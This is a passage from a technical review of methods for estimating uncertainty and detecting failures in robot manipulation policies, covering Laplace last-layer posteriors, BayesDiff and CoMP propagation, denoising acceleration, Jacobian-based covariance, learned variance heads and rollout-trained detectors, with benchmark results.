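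The score also can't detect when a policy ignores its instructions, because the policy returns the same actions for every paraphrase even while it carries out the wrong task. Conversely, some disagreement may be correct because the paraphrase has changed the task. One of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases that a language model had accepted as equivalent and judged that 78 changed the task.

Changing the inputs requires no training but does require extra queries. Running OpenVLA-OFT with four instructions took 2.98 times as long as running it with one, even though the software processed the camera images only once. The policy must repeat that processing for each altered set of images or perturbed backbone.

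## Can a posterior over the weights be fitted after training?

The Laplace approximation estimates how closely the demonstrations determine each weight, whereas adding equal noise to every weight ignores these differences. It measures how the training loss curves around the trained weights. A weight is closely determined if a small change to it raises the loss sharply, but if the loss barely changes, many other values would have fitted the demonstrations about as well. Measuring the curvature requires a pass over training data but no further training. According to *Laplace Redux* (2021), the method performs on par with other approximations of the posterior, typically with much less computation.

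### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The method replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\nabla^2_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right]_{\theta=\hat\theta}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss summed over the data. The penalty on large weights acts as the prior, so a weight that has no effect on the loss keeps a variance of $1/\lambda$.

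The matrix of second derivatives has a row and a column for every weight, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out. For π_0, which has 3.3 billion weights, the matrix would have about $10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore often use a last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the rest at their trained values.

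In π_0.5 and SmolVLA, the final layer is linear. It multiplies a vector of features $\phi$, computed by the rest of the network, by a weight matrix to give the velocity. With a squared-error loss and noise of variance 1, the posterior for the weights behind velocity coordinate $d$ has a simple form:

$$\Sigma_d=\left(\sum_n\phi_n\phi_n^{\top}+\lambda I\right)^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v_d)=\phi^{\top}\Sigma_d\,\phi$$

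The sum runs over the training examples. The variance is small if the current features resemble those of many examples, and large if they point in a direction that the examples rarely covered. This formula gives the posterior variances in the earlier example with two weights. The formula contains no demonstrated actions, so the variance of a single velocity depends only on how unfamiliar the features are.

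For a regression head with a linear final layer, a similar formula would give the variance of the action directly. But the L1 loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a monitor would need to replace it with something like products of first derivatives. The robot experiments below all use flow-matching policies, which have a different problem.

### Why BayesDiff's variance shrinks

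A flow-matching policy builds its action chunk in $N$ steps. An error in one velocity changes the point at which the network predicts the next velocity, so a monitor has to propagate the weight uncertainty through all the steps. The direct method is to draw one set of weights from the posterior, use it for every step, repeat this with other sets of weights while keeping the generation noise fixed, and measure the spread of the finished chunks. Each set of weights requires another run of the action expert, but the backbone only has to process the scene once.

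Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, instead calculated the variance step by step. They designed the method for diffusion models that generate images. For a flow-matching policy, let $x_i$ be the partly formed chunk after $i$ steps, $v_i$ its uncertain velocity and $\delta=1/N$ the step size. The variance of each number in the chunk then follows

$$P_{i+1}=P_i+2\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,v_i)+\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_i)$$

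starting from $P_0=0$, because the generation noise is fixed. To estimate the covariance, BayesDiff samples several partly formed chunks from the current mean and variance and computes their velocities with the trained weights.

This recursion is correct for an Euler step, but BayesDiff's covariance ignores the dependence between the weights at each step and the chunk they have produced so far. A set of weights that pushed the chunk too far to the left in earlier steps will tend to push it left again. BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, so the errors partly cancel.

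Suppose an action is a single number and its velocity is a constant but unknown weight with variance 1. After all the steps the action has moved by exactly that weight, so its true variance is 1. With ten steps, BayesDiff adds $0.1^2\times1=0.01$ each time:

| Steps completed | True variance | BayesDiff's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With 100 steps, the final values would be 1 and 0.01.

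Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, prove that this shrinkage is general. They make two assumptions. The trained velocities at two partly formed chunks differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the chunks, and the posterior variance of the velocity, summed over all coordinates, never exceeds some $\sigma^2_{\max}$. Each step then multiplies the existing variance by at most $(1+L/N)^2$, which comes to at most $e^{2L}$ over the whole path. Each step also adds at most $\sigma^2_{\max}/N^2$ of new variance from the weights. Adding up $N$ such contributions gives

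$$\mathrm{tr}\,P_N\le\frac{e^{2L}\sigma^2_{\max}}{N}$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ sums the variances of all numbers in the chunk. More steps follow the learned flow more accurately, yet they drive the reported uncertainty towards zero. Keeping the covariances between different numbers in the chunk does not prevent this. Some diffusion samplers also add fresh noise at every step. For these, the total need not vanish, but the part of the bound that comes from the weights still does.

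The bound shows the trend but can't be used to predict the amount of shrinkage in a particular policy. In the toy case with actions +1 and −1, the exact velocity field becomes arbitrarily steep as $\tau$ approaches 1, so no finite $L$ holds. A trained network is smoother, but $e^{2L}$ can still be very large.

An uncertainty score that is too small can still rank outputs usefully. Kou and colleagues generated 60,000 images with a model trained on ImageNet and discarded the 10,000 with the highest uncertainty. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones, was 6.81 for the remaining images, compared with 7.24 for a random selection. This small improvement shows that the score contained some information about image quality.

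### Carrying the weights along

Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), the method that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues propose, also tracks how the chunk's deviation depends on the weights. Let $J^x_i$ and $J^\theta_i$ be the derivatives of the velocity with respect to the chunk and the last-layer weights, and define $F_i=I+\delta J^x_i$ and $B_i=\delta J^\theta_i$. CoMP carries two matrices, the covariance $P_i$ of the chunk and the covariance $C_i$ between the chunk and the weights:

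$$C_{i+1}=F_iC_i+B_i\Sigma$$

$$P_{i+1}=F_iP_iF_i^{\top}+F_iC_iB_i^{\top}+B_iC_i^{\top}F_i^{\top}+B_i\Sigma B_i^{\top}$$

Both $P_i$ and $C_i$ start at zero. In the equation for $P_{i+1}$, the term with $P_i$ describes how the flow stretches or squeezes existing deviations, and the term with $\Sigma$ adds the weights' effect at the current step. The two terms with $C_i$ account for the fact that the same weights also acted at earlier steps, which BayesDiff leaves out. In the example with one unknown weight, $F_i=1$, $B_i=1/N$ and $\Sigma=1$, so $C_i=i/N$ and $P_i=(i/N)^2$. The final variance $P_N$ is therefore 1 for any number of steps.

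Under the same two assumptions, CoMP's variance is at most $e^{2L}\sigma^2_{\max}$, without the division by $N$. The earlier proof of collapse therefore does not apply to CoMP, though its variance may still be inaccurate.

The two versions of CoMP are based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object and the uncertainty about its position. CoMP-EKF follows the extended Kalman filter and computes the exact slope $J^x_i$ at the mean path. This takes one backward pass through the action expert for each of the $D$ numbers in the chunk, at every step. CoMP-UKF follows the unscented Kalman filter, which places $2D+1$ points around the mean, moves each one with the trained velocity field and computes the new mean and covariance from the moved points. These points can capture curvature in the velocity field that the slope at a single position misses.

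Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested both versions of CoMP on three simulated tasks from robomimic, a manipulation benchmark: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They trained a small flow-matching policy for each task and generated chunks in 50 steps. For 150 observations per task, they compared each method's total variance with that of 6,000 chunks, each generated with one fixed draw from the posterior. BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of this reference variance, depending on the task, while both CoMP versions were within 0.2% of it.

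In the constant-velocity example, BayesDiff would get only 2% at 50 steps. BayesDiff probably does better here because a real policy's velocity errors are only partly correlated across steps, and the flow corrects some of the early ones.

The number of steps changes BayesDiff's ranking of observations as well as the size of its scores. An alarm threshold set from those scores would compensate if they all shrank by the same factor, but it cannot correct the ranking. The researchers took the ten observations per task with the highest reference uncertainty and the ten with the lowest, then repeated the test with 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. BayesDiff placed at most 40% of them correctly, and its order changed with the number of steps. CoMP placed 77% to 93% correctly, and its order was stable.

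The reference in these tests comes from the same last-layer posterior that CoMP uses, so the close match confirms that CoMP carries the uncertainty through generation correctly, but not that the posterior captures what the policy doesn't know.

### The augmented head

The uncertainty estimate from a posterior over the last layer depends only on the features that reach that layer. Training rewards features that help predict the next velocity, so the network may discard other details of the scene or the instruction. If two instructions produce similar features, they get similar uncertainty estimates, even if one is far less like the training data.

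*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) describes a way to widen the last layer without changing a network's predictions. It adds hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero, so they have no effect on the output, but the posterior still assigns those weights a variance. The original method trains the added units on examples from outside the training distribution. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this by reusing embeddings $c(o)$ that the policy has already computed from the observation:

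$$v=\theta\,\phi+0\cdot c(o)$$

For π_0.5, they average the image embeddings from each of two cameras and the embeddings of the instruction, then add the three averages to the inputs of the last layer. This raises the number of inputs from 1,024 to 7,168 and the size of the posterior from 4 to 206 megabytes, still less than 3% of the size of the policy's weights. With the same fitting data and prior, the added inputs never reduce the velocity variance.

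They tested this augmented head on ten tabletop tasks in RoboLab, a simulator with realistic images. Each task had three instructions of decreasing precision. For one task, the most precise instruction named a yellow banana and a red bowl, and the vaguest was "Put the fruit in the bowl". They computed uncertainty at the first observation and changed only the wording. With the plain head, the policy succeeded less often as the instructions became vaguer, but all the uncertainty scores they tested stayed nearly constant. All but one of these scores rose when they used the augmented head.

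But the rise could also have occurred because the vaguer instructions were less familiar. The researchers fitted the posterior partly on successful rollouts with the most precise wording. The added variance depends on how unusual an observation's embedding is, whether or not that affects the action. This makes the score more like the novelty detectors that raised many false alarms on LIBERO-Plus.

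### Other scores from the same posterior

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues compared CoMP with three more scores from research on image generation, all adapted to draw their models from the last-layer posterior:

- Generative uncertainty (GU), from Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, is the entropy of the finished outputs when each draw of the weights generates a whole output from the same starting noise.
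- DECU, from Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, follows one path until late in generation and then estimates the mutual information from the distances between the models' next predictions.
- DEUA, from Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Epistemic Uncertainty with Asymmetric Learning for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, adds a little noise to a finished output and measures how much the models' results for a single denoising step vary.

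Jazbec and colleagues found that GU identified poor images much better than BayesDiff. Keeping the same weights throughout generation may have helped, but GU also compares images by content instead of pixel by pixel, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

Berry and colleagues found direct evidence that DECU responds to missing data. They trained an ensemble on classes with 1, 10, 100 or 1,300 images each, and uncertainty was higher on average for classes with fewer images. However, the estimate can't exceed $\ln M$ for $M$ models, and it reaches this ceiling once their predictions are far apart. This is why DECU was the only score that did not rise with vaguer instructions in RoboLab.

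### Detecting failures

CoMP's score for failure detection is the variance of the sum of all actions in the chunk, which depends on whether the actions' errors accumulate or cancel. If two successive movements each have variance 1, their sum has variance 4 when their errors are always equal and 0 when the errors always cancel.

The researchers changed the starting positions in the three robomimic tasks and recorded 350 rollouts per task. They also ran π_0.5 on nine tasks from LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts each. They had not fine-tuned the policy on these tasks, and chose them because it succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts. They set each threshold using 20 successful rollouts. The table gives balanced accuracy with the plain and augmented heads, and the time per decision for π_0.5 on an NVIDIA A100. VFD is the velocity-field disagreement described earlier, measured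 here between 16 draws from the posterior.

| Score | robomimic, plain | robomimic, augmented | LIBERO-90, plain | LIBERO-90, augmented | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.633 | 0.664 | 0.91 |
| DECU | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.53 |
| DEUA | 0.757 | 0.771 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.50 |
| GU | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.94 |
| VFD | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.757 | 0.613 | 1.80 |
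| CoMP-EKF | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.679 | 2.13 |
| CoMP-UKF | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 1.85 |

CoMP-UKF had the highest accuracy on LIBERO-90, at 0.794. It also had the highest timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms, at 0.643. In the failures it detected, the first alarm came on average 47% of the way through the maximum rollout length. These figures imply that it detected roughly 64% of failures and raised false alarms in about 5% of successes.

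The lead over GU's 0.770 is small. With 450 rollouts, about half of them failures, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The comparison between methods is somewhat more precise than that because they all scored the same rollouts. On robomimic, several scores are nearly tied. The augmented head isn't a reliable improvement, since it lowered VFD's accuracy on LIBERO-90 by 14 points.

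Accurate propagation also doesn't fully explain CoMP-UKF's result. CoMP-EKF matched the reference variance just as closely in the robomimic test but was 11 points less accurate on LIBERO-90 with the augmented head. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues attribute the gap to errors from using only local slopes.

They also drew 141 sets of weights from the augmented posterior and scored the resulting chunks as CoMP does. This takes as many network evaluations per step as CoMP-UKF, but it reached 0.763 on LIBERO-90, 3 points below CoMP-UKF, even though CoMP is meant to approximate drawing weights. Random variation between draws could explain some of the difference, but CoMP-UKF may also benefit from how it departs from the posterior.

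### Trained copies still do better on robomimic

The researchers also trained a second policy for each robomimic task. With two policies, VFD reached a balanced accuracy of 0.831 and DECU 0.825, compared with 0.775 for the best score from a single policy. VFD allows the most direct comparison, because the same type of score reached only 0.772 when computed from 16 draws from the plain last-layer posterior. That gap was widest on the nut task, where the two policies reached 0.822 and the posterior draws 0.698.

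A likely reason is that all draws from a last-layer posterior share the same features. Separately trained policies can differ in how they represent the scene, which also seemed to matter when Römer and colleagues perturbed SmolVLA's weights. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* that last-layer approximations are insufficient for diffusion models, and instead use a random subset of all the weights. A similar posterior for robot policies could include uncertainty about the features, but CoMP would need more computation because it relies on the simple derivatives of a linear last layer.

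The LIBERO-90 test did not include a trained ensemble, so it is unclear whether the gap also exists for a large pretrained policy whose copies would share a base model. A last-layer posterior is still easier to obtain than an ensemble. Fitting one took less than half a minute on robomimic, where training another policy took 8 to 49 minutes. For π_0.5, the fit took 21 minutes.

### The cost of each decision

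Fitting the posterior takes little compute, but using it while the robot moves is slow. In the LIBERO-90 test, π_0.5 executed five actions per decision, which would last 0.2 seconds at 25 actions per second. CoMP-UKF took 1.85 seconds, and every score computed from the posterior took at least 0.5 seconds. DEUA needs only one step beyond normal generation, so much of its 0.5 seconds is probably the policy's own computing time.

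CoMP also needs more computation as the chunk gets longer. π_0.5 predicted ten actions with seven numbers each, so CoMP-UKF used 141 points per step. With SmolVLA's 50 actions, it needed 701 points, and the time per decision rose to 3.38 seconds for CoMP-UKF and 10.98 seconds for CoMP-EKF.

A trained second copy can be faster to use. Römer and colleagues' two-member VFD took about 0.26 seconds per query for SmolVLA, including the time to run the policy, but it ran on a newer graphics processor and made fewer comparisons. CoMP's speed matters less when scoring recorded demonstrations. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also tested this scoring as a way to choose fine-tuning data.

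## Can uncertainty be read from a single generation pass?

A flow-matching policy usually generates an action chunk in about ten steps, computing a velocity at each step, and normally discards these velocities. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate uncertainty without extra chunks, a second model or a posterior. Its score measures how far the path from noise to action departs from a straight line at constant speed.

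### Why a single possible action gives a straight path

The velocity formula from the toy case with actions +1 and −1 holds in general, with $m$ as the average of all the action chunks that could have produced the partly formed chunk $x$:

$$v(x,\tau,o)=\frac{m(x,\tau,o)-x}{1-\tau}$$

If only one chunk $A^*$ is possible, $m$ equals $A^*$ everywhere. Generation from the noise $A^0$ then follows a straight line at the constant velocity $A^*-A^0$. Euler integration reproduces this line exactly with any number of steps.

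If several chunks are possible, $m$ can change along the way. Differentiating $v$ along the path, where $x$ itself moves at velocity $v$, gives

$$\frac{dv}{d\tau}=\frac{1}{1-\tau}\left(\frac{dm}{d\tau}-v\right)+\frac{m-x}{(1-\tau)^2}=\frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\frac{dm}{d\tau}$$

The other terms cancel because $(m-x)/(1-\tau)$ is $v$. The velocity therefore changes only when the average that the chunk is heading for changes.

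This happens in the toy case when, for example, generation starts at 0.5 and takes ten steps. At first $m$ is 0, so the velocity is −0.5 and the action falls to about 0.35. By then $m$ is greater than the action, so the action reverses direction and reaches +1 at a velocity of about 1.57.

### From the velocity field to a covariance

The slope of the velocity field also gives the size of the remaining uncertainty. A mixture $x$ is Gaussian around $\tau A$ with standard deviation $1-\tau$, so the probability of a final chunk $A$ given $x$ is proportional to

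$$p(A\mid o)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\tau A\rVert^2}{2(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

When the square is expanded, only the term $\tau A^\top x/(1-\tau)^2$ in the exponent involves both $A$ and $x$. Moving $x$ in some direction thus gives more weight to chunks that lie further in that direction. Differentiating the weighted average $m$ gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}=\frac{\tau}{(1-\tau)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A\mid x,o)$$

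Let $J=\partial v/\partial x$ be the Jacobian of the velocity field. The formula for $v$ implies $\partial m/\partial x=I+(1-\tau)J$, and combining the two results gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A\mid x,o)=\frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\left[I+(1-\tau)J\right]$$

*Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (Lv, Xing et al., 2026) derives the same identity for image generation. In the toy case, the identity gives $1-m^2$, the variance of an action that is always +1 or −1 and has mean $m$. If only one action is possible, the covariance is zero and $J=-I/(1-\tau)$, so the field pulls neighbouring chunks together equally in every direction. In an exact field, any other $J$ means more than one action is still possible.

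### Denoising acceleration

Computing $J$ requires extra passes through the network. Rao and colleagues avoid this by measuring only how the velocity changes along the path the policy has already taken. If $v_0,\dots,v_{p-1}$ are the first $p$ velocities, their score, denoising acceleration or accel, is

$$\mathrm{accel}_p=\frac{p\sum_{i=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_i-v_{i-1}\rVert}{\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

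Accel is the total change in velocity divided by the average speed. For example, take four velocities of length 1: (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The successive changes have lengths 0, 0.632 and 0.283, for a total of 0.915. The average speed is 1, so accel is about 0.92. It is 0 for a constant velocity and about 2.6 for the toy path that turns round.

Rao and colleagues also test straightness, the distance between the start and end of the path divided by the path's length. The four velocities add up to (3.4, 1.4), which has length 3.68, so straightness is 3.68/4, also about 0.92, but here 1 means perfectly straight. Accel also rises when the speed changes along a straight line, whereas straightness stays at 1.

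Rao and colleagues prove that, for small spreads, accel averaged over the starting noise rises in proportion to the variance of the final action, when accel is measured on a path that stops short of the end. A single path can miss the spread. For example, if the possible actions differ only in height and the noise starts at their average height, the path can be perfectly straight. An exact match has probability zero, but near matches make individual readings noisy.

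### How well accel tracks resampled actions

To test the score, Rao and colleagues drew several chunks for each observation and took the largest distance between any two as the spread. They computed the Spearman correlation between accel and this spread, which is 1 if both rank the observations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The benchmarks were D3IL (a robot steers around six obstacles), LIBERO, and RoboCasa (simulated kitchens). Each cell gives the correlation for the full path, then for the best prefix, with the number of steps in that prefix.

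| Policy | D3IL | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0.5 | 0.83; 0.84 (9 of 10) | 0.54; 0.79 (5 of 10) | 0.38; 0.68 (3 of 10) |
| SmolVLA | 0.73; 0.83 (7 of 10) | 0.52; 0.64 (6 of 10) | 0.64; 0.82 (4 of 10) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.62; 0.64 (3 of 4) | 0.66; 0.66 (4 of 4) | 0.57; 0.59 (3 of 4) |
| VLA-JEPA | n/a | 0.68; 0.68 (4 of 4) | 0.55; 0.59 (3 of 4) |
| Small test model | 0.68; 0.73 (8 of 10) | n/a | n/a |

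All 12 correlations are positive, so accel recovers much of the ranking that resampling gives, with almost no extra computation. The best-prefix values are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each prefix by its correlation on the same data. They also pooled observations from many tasks, so part of the agreement may come from differences between tasks.

*GeoAAC* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) provides a separate check with GR00T N1.5. The team drew 32 chunks for each of 200 LIBERO observations and computed nearly the same ratio as accel. This ratio correlated positively with the variance of the samples, both for the first few actions of the chunk and for all 16.

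### Why leaving out the last steps helps

The large velocity changes near the end of the path are a poor measure of the spread of possible actions. Suppose these actions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and a small standard deviation $s$. At the start, the velocity points from the noise to the mean, so it is $-A^0$. At the end, the mixture of noise and action is the action itself and contains no information about the noise, whose average is 0, so the velocity equals the final action, $sA^0$. Between the start and the end, the velocity therefore changes by $1+s$ times the size of $A^0$. This factor is 1.01 for $s=0.01$ and 1.001 for $s=0.001$, although the first spread is ten times the second.

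Most of this change happens within about $s$ of the end. With ten steps, the policy computes its last velocity at $\tau=0.9$, so very small spreads have little effect on accel, while larger ones can push it towards an upper limit. Numerical errors are also greatest near the end. But very short prefixes contain only one or two velocity changes, so the network's own errors can hide the signal.

If this account is right, the best prefix should be shorter where the actions vary more. For π_0.5, the best prefix fell from nine steps on D3IL to five on LIBERO and three on RoboCasa, the hardest of the three. Chen and colleagues likewise found that late velocity changes were the largest but correlated less with the variance than those in the middle, and their method gives the late changes less weight.

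### Reading each arm separately

Because the velocity has a separate entry for every number in the chunk, a monitor can compute accel for one part of the robot. Rao and colleagues did this on a real two-armed robot that used π_0.5 to sort medical supplies. Partway through a rollout, an operator covered the camera on the left wrist. The left arm's accel rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095 over the rest of the rollout, while the right arm's barely changed. The left arm's score crossed its alarm threshold 1.2 seconds after the camera was covered, while the right arm's took 16.5 seconds. Covering the right camera gave the same pattern with the arms swapped.

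These two rollouts show that the score can help locate a problem, but the cause of the increase is ambiguous. A covered camera hides information about the object's location, which can leave several actions plausible even for a perfectly trained policy. It also produces an image that is probably rare or absent in the demonstrations.

### Is this epistemic uncertainty?

In theory, accel does not measure epistemic uncertainty. The covariance in the identity describes how much actions vary under one model for one observation. Rao and colleagues call it "aleatoric in nature" and say that it contains no information about uncertainty over the model's parameters. Like the spread of sampled actions, accel rises when either +1 or −1 would be harmless, and it is 0 when the policy maps all noise straight to one wrong action. Accel can still detect many failures.

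The link to missing data rests on the observation that a trained network's velocity field can become irregular on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the paths bend. To illustrate this, Rao and colleagues trained a small model on six observations, three with one correct action and three with two, and then gave it observations that lay between the training examples. The final actions varied more for a familiar observation with two correct actions (an average standard deviation of 0.75) than for an unfamiliar observation (0.44). For a familiar observation with one correct action, the figure was 0.08.

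The researchers also chose these examples for contrast. They picked the unfamiliar observation with the most sharply curved paths from three candidates, so the illustration shows that irregular fields can occur but not how often.

Training choices also affect the shape of the path. *WarmPrior* (2026) reports straighter paths after changing the distribution of the starting noise. A higher accel in one policy than in another is therefore not evidence that the first was trained on less relevant data.

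### Computing the covariance directly

A monitor can also use the identity without the shortcut. The total variance of the final chunk depends only on the trace of $J$, the divergence that makes exact likelihoods require so much computation. Here the monitor needs the trace at only one flow time and can estimate it with random probes. If each entry of a vector $r$ is +1 or −1 at random, $r^\top Jr$ equals the trace on average, and each probe takes one differentiation pass.

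*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) applied this to π_0.5 with 40 probes at $\tau=0.9$. Generating a chunk and its score took 204 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, compared with 68 milliseconds for the policy alone and 583 milliseconds for a score based on the entropy of 20 sampled chunks. The two scores correlated at 0.88.

They differ most when a task has several valid solutions. The spread of sampled chunks splits into two parts:

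$$\mathrm{Cov}(A\mid o)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}(A\mid x,o)\right]+\mathrm{Cov}_x\left(m(x,\tau,o)\right)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains around a partly formed chunk, and the second is the variation between chunks heading for different actions. On the toy path, the remaining variance is about 0.001 by $\tau=0.7$, while the total variance is 1. Ben-Ami and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the robot puts two moka pots on a stove and can start with either. Sampled entropy was much higher on this task than on others, but their score rose only modestly.

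This makes the score less sensitive to harmless choices but does not make it epistemic. There is some evidence that the score rises in unfamiliar scenes. As Ben-Ami and colleagues moved objects further from their usual positions, π_0.5's success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.2% and the average score rose with each shift. The rise was clearest at $\tau=0.5$. They used $\tau=0.9$, where the score agreed best with sampled entropy, because they wanted to decide how many actions to execute before the next query. That setting may not be the best one for detecting gaps in the training data.

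Lv and colleagues report a stronger result for images. They mixed images with noise, had the model reconstruct them, and compared its uncertainty with the reconstruction error. At $\tau=0.9$ the rank correlation was 0.97, versus 0.42 for an ensemble of five models. But in an exact model, the trace of this covariance is by definition the expected squared error of the reconstruction. The test therefore confirms that the identity works well in a trained network on images like its training data, but it does not show that the score detects unfamiliar inputs better than an ensemble.

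In unfamiliar scenes, the formula may not return a valid covariance. A trained network can give a negative variance, which an exact field never does, and Lv and colleagues replace negative totals with zero.

### Training the policy to output a variance

A policy can also learn to predict its own variance. For each number in the chunk, the network outputs a velocity $\bar v$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises

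$$\frac{\left(\bar v-(A-\varepsilon)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

A large $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own, so the best $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error. Since $A-\varepsilon=(A-x)/(1-\tau)$, even a perfect velocity prediction leaves an error with covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(A\mid x,o)/(1-\tau)^2$. The variance head therefore learns the quantity that the Jacobian gives, up to a known factor. This moves the computation from the robot to training. In Lv and colleagues' comparison on images, a variance head took about 15 hours to train and then 0.018 seconds per sample, while the Jacobian method needed no training but took 9.2 seconds per sample.

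*SUREFlow* (2026) uses a variance head in a robot policy with 179 million parameters. After generating an action, the policy adjusts the parts of the action with high predicted variance. This raised average success on LIBERO from 85% to 92%, with no visible increase in the reported model size or computation. The gain suggests that the variance is useful for correcting actions, but *SUREFlow* does not compare the variance with failures or with the amount of training data.

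*Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) tries to measure the model's own error instead. It estimates the exact average velocity from a batch of training examples and uses it to correct the loss for variation that no model could predict. But on ImageNet this correction was almost zero after the first tenth of generation, so for most of generation the head learns nearly the same spread as it would without the correction.

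The method then carries the variance through the generation steps with an update like BayesDiff's, so the final variance should also shrink as the number of steps grows. When the variance was updated every fourth step, the method needed 24% to 36% more computation than generation alone, much less than BayesDiff needed.

The scores contained some information about missing data. On ImageNet, small regions of generated images tended to have higher predicted variance when they were less like real images. The rank correlation was 0.54 at the higher of two resolutions, compared with 0.18 for BayesDiff. However, the loss trains the head only on familiar examples, so the head's output for an unfamiliar scene is an extrapolation.

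The evidence from robot control is weaker. In 1,000 rollouts of Push-T, the policy succeeded 62.7% of the time. Stopping every rollout whose score crossed a strict threshold raised the success rate among the rest to 91.0%, but it stopped 87.8% of all rollouts. These figures imply that the threshold stopped about 97% of the rollouts that would have failed and about 82% of those that would have succeeded. A looser threshold stopped 62.9% of rollouts, and 77.6% of the rest succeeded, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.62.

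## What do detectors trained on recorded rollouts add?

The scores described so far come mostly from a policy's own weights and outputs. A monitor can also use a detector, a separate model trained on recorded rollouts. Some detectors learn only from successful rollouts and treat unfamiliar observations as a warning. Others learn from both successes and failures and estimate the chance of failure directly.

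### Learning from successes only

In random network distillation (RND), the method behind RND-OE, the failure score is the error of a predictor $f_\theta$ that has learned to copy a fixed random target network $g$ on successful rollouts:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(o)=\lVert f_\theta(o)-g(o)\rVert$$

The predictor can learn the target's arbitrary outputs only where it has data. Suppose the target $g=g_1x_1+g_2x_2$ and the predictor $f=f_1x_1+f_2x_2$ are both linear, and all four weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. As in the earlier example with two weights, every training observation is $(2,0)$. Training moves $f_1$ to $g_1$ but leaves $f_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ is always zero. The error at $(2,0)$ is then 0, while the expected squared error at $(0,1)$ is 2, whether $x_2$ represents the position of a cup or the colour of the wall behind it.

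Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced logpZO, which uses a flow model $u$, trained on successful rollouts, to carry an observation $o$ to noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector:

$$Z_o=o+\int_0^1u(x^{\tau},\tau)\,d\tau,\quad x^0=o,\qquad s(o)=\lVert Z_o\rVert^2$$

Familiar observations map to roughly standard Gaussian noise, so their score is close to the number of dimensions. Unfamiliar ones tend to map to points farther from the origin. The flow model also defines a probability density for the observation, but computing it requires the divergence of the velocity field, which takes a lot of computation.

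A score that leaves out the divergence can miss some unfamiliar observations. If half the training observations are near −1 and half near +1, an observation of 0 is far from both groups, but by symmetry an exact flow leaves it at 0, which gives it the lowest possible score.

A simpler method, PCA-kmeans, compresses the policy's image features with principal component analysis and groups the training observations into 64 clusters. Its score is the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster centre.

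Xu and colleagues used a framework called FAIL-Detect to compare nine scores that need no recorded failures. They tested diffusion and flow-matching policies on four simulated robomimic tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the simulated rollouts. In the real-robot tests, they crumpled the towel and placed a spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the demonstrations had only white and grey ones.

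Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot when the best score was chosen separately for each setting. A user has to pick a score in advance, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. logpZO and RND were the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 and 10, respectively, of the 16 simulated comparisons that used flow-matching policies. logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per query, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which sampled 256 action chunks.

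False alarms were the main problem on the real robot. With thresholds set from the unmodified scenes, most scores flagged many successful rollouts in the changed scenes, and some flagged nearly all. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and could reasonably count as failures. They also tried setting thresholds from successful rollouts in the changed scene, but this requires new recordings for each environment. Another weakness was that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

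### Requiring two warnings

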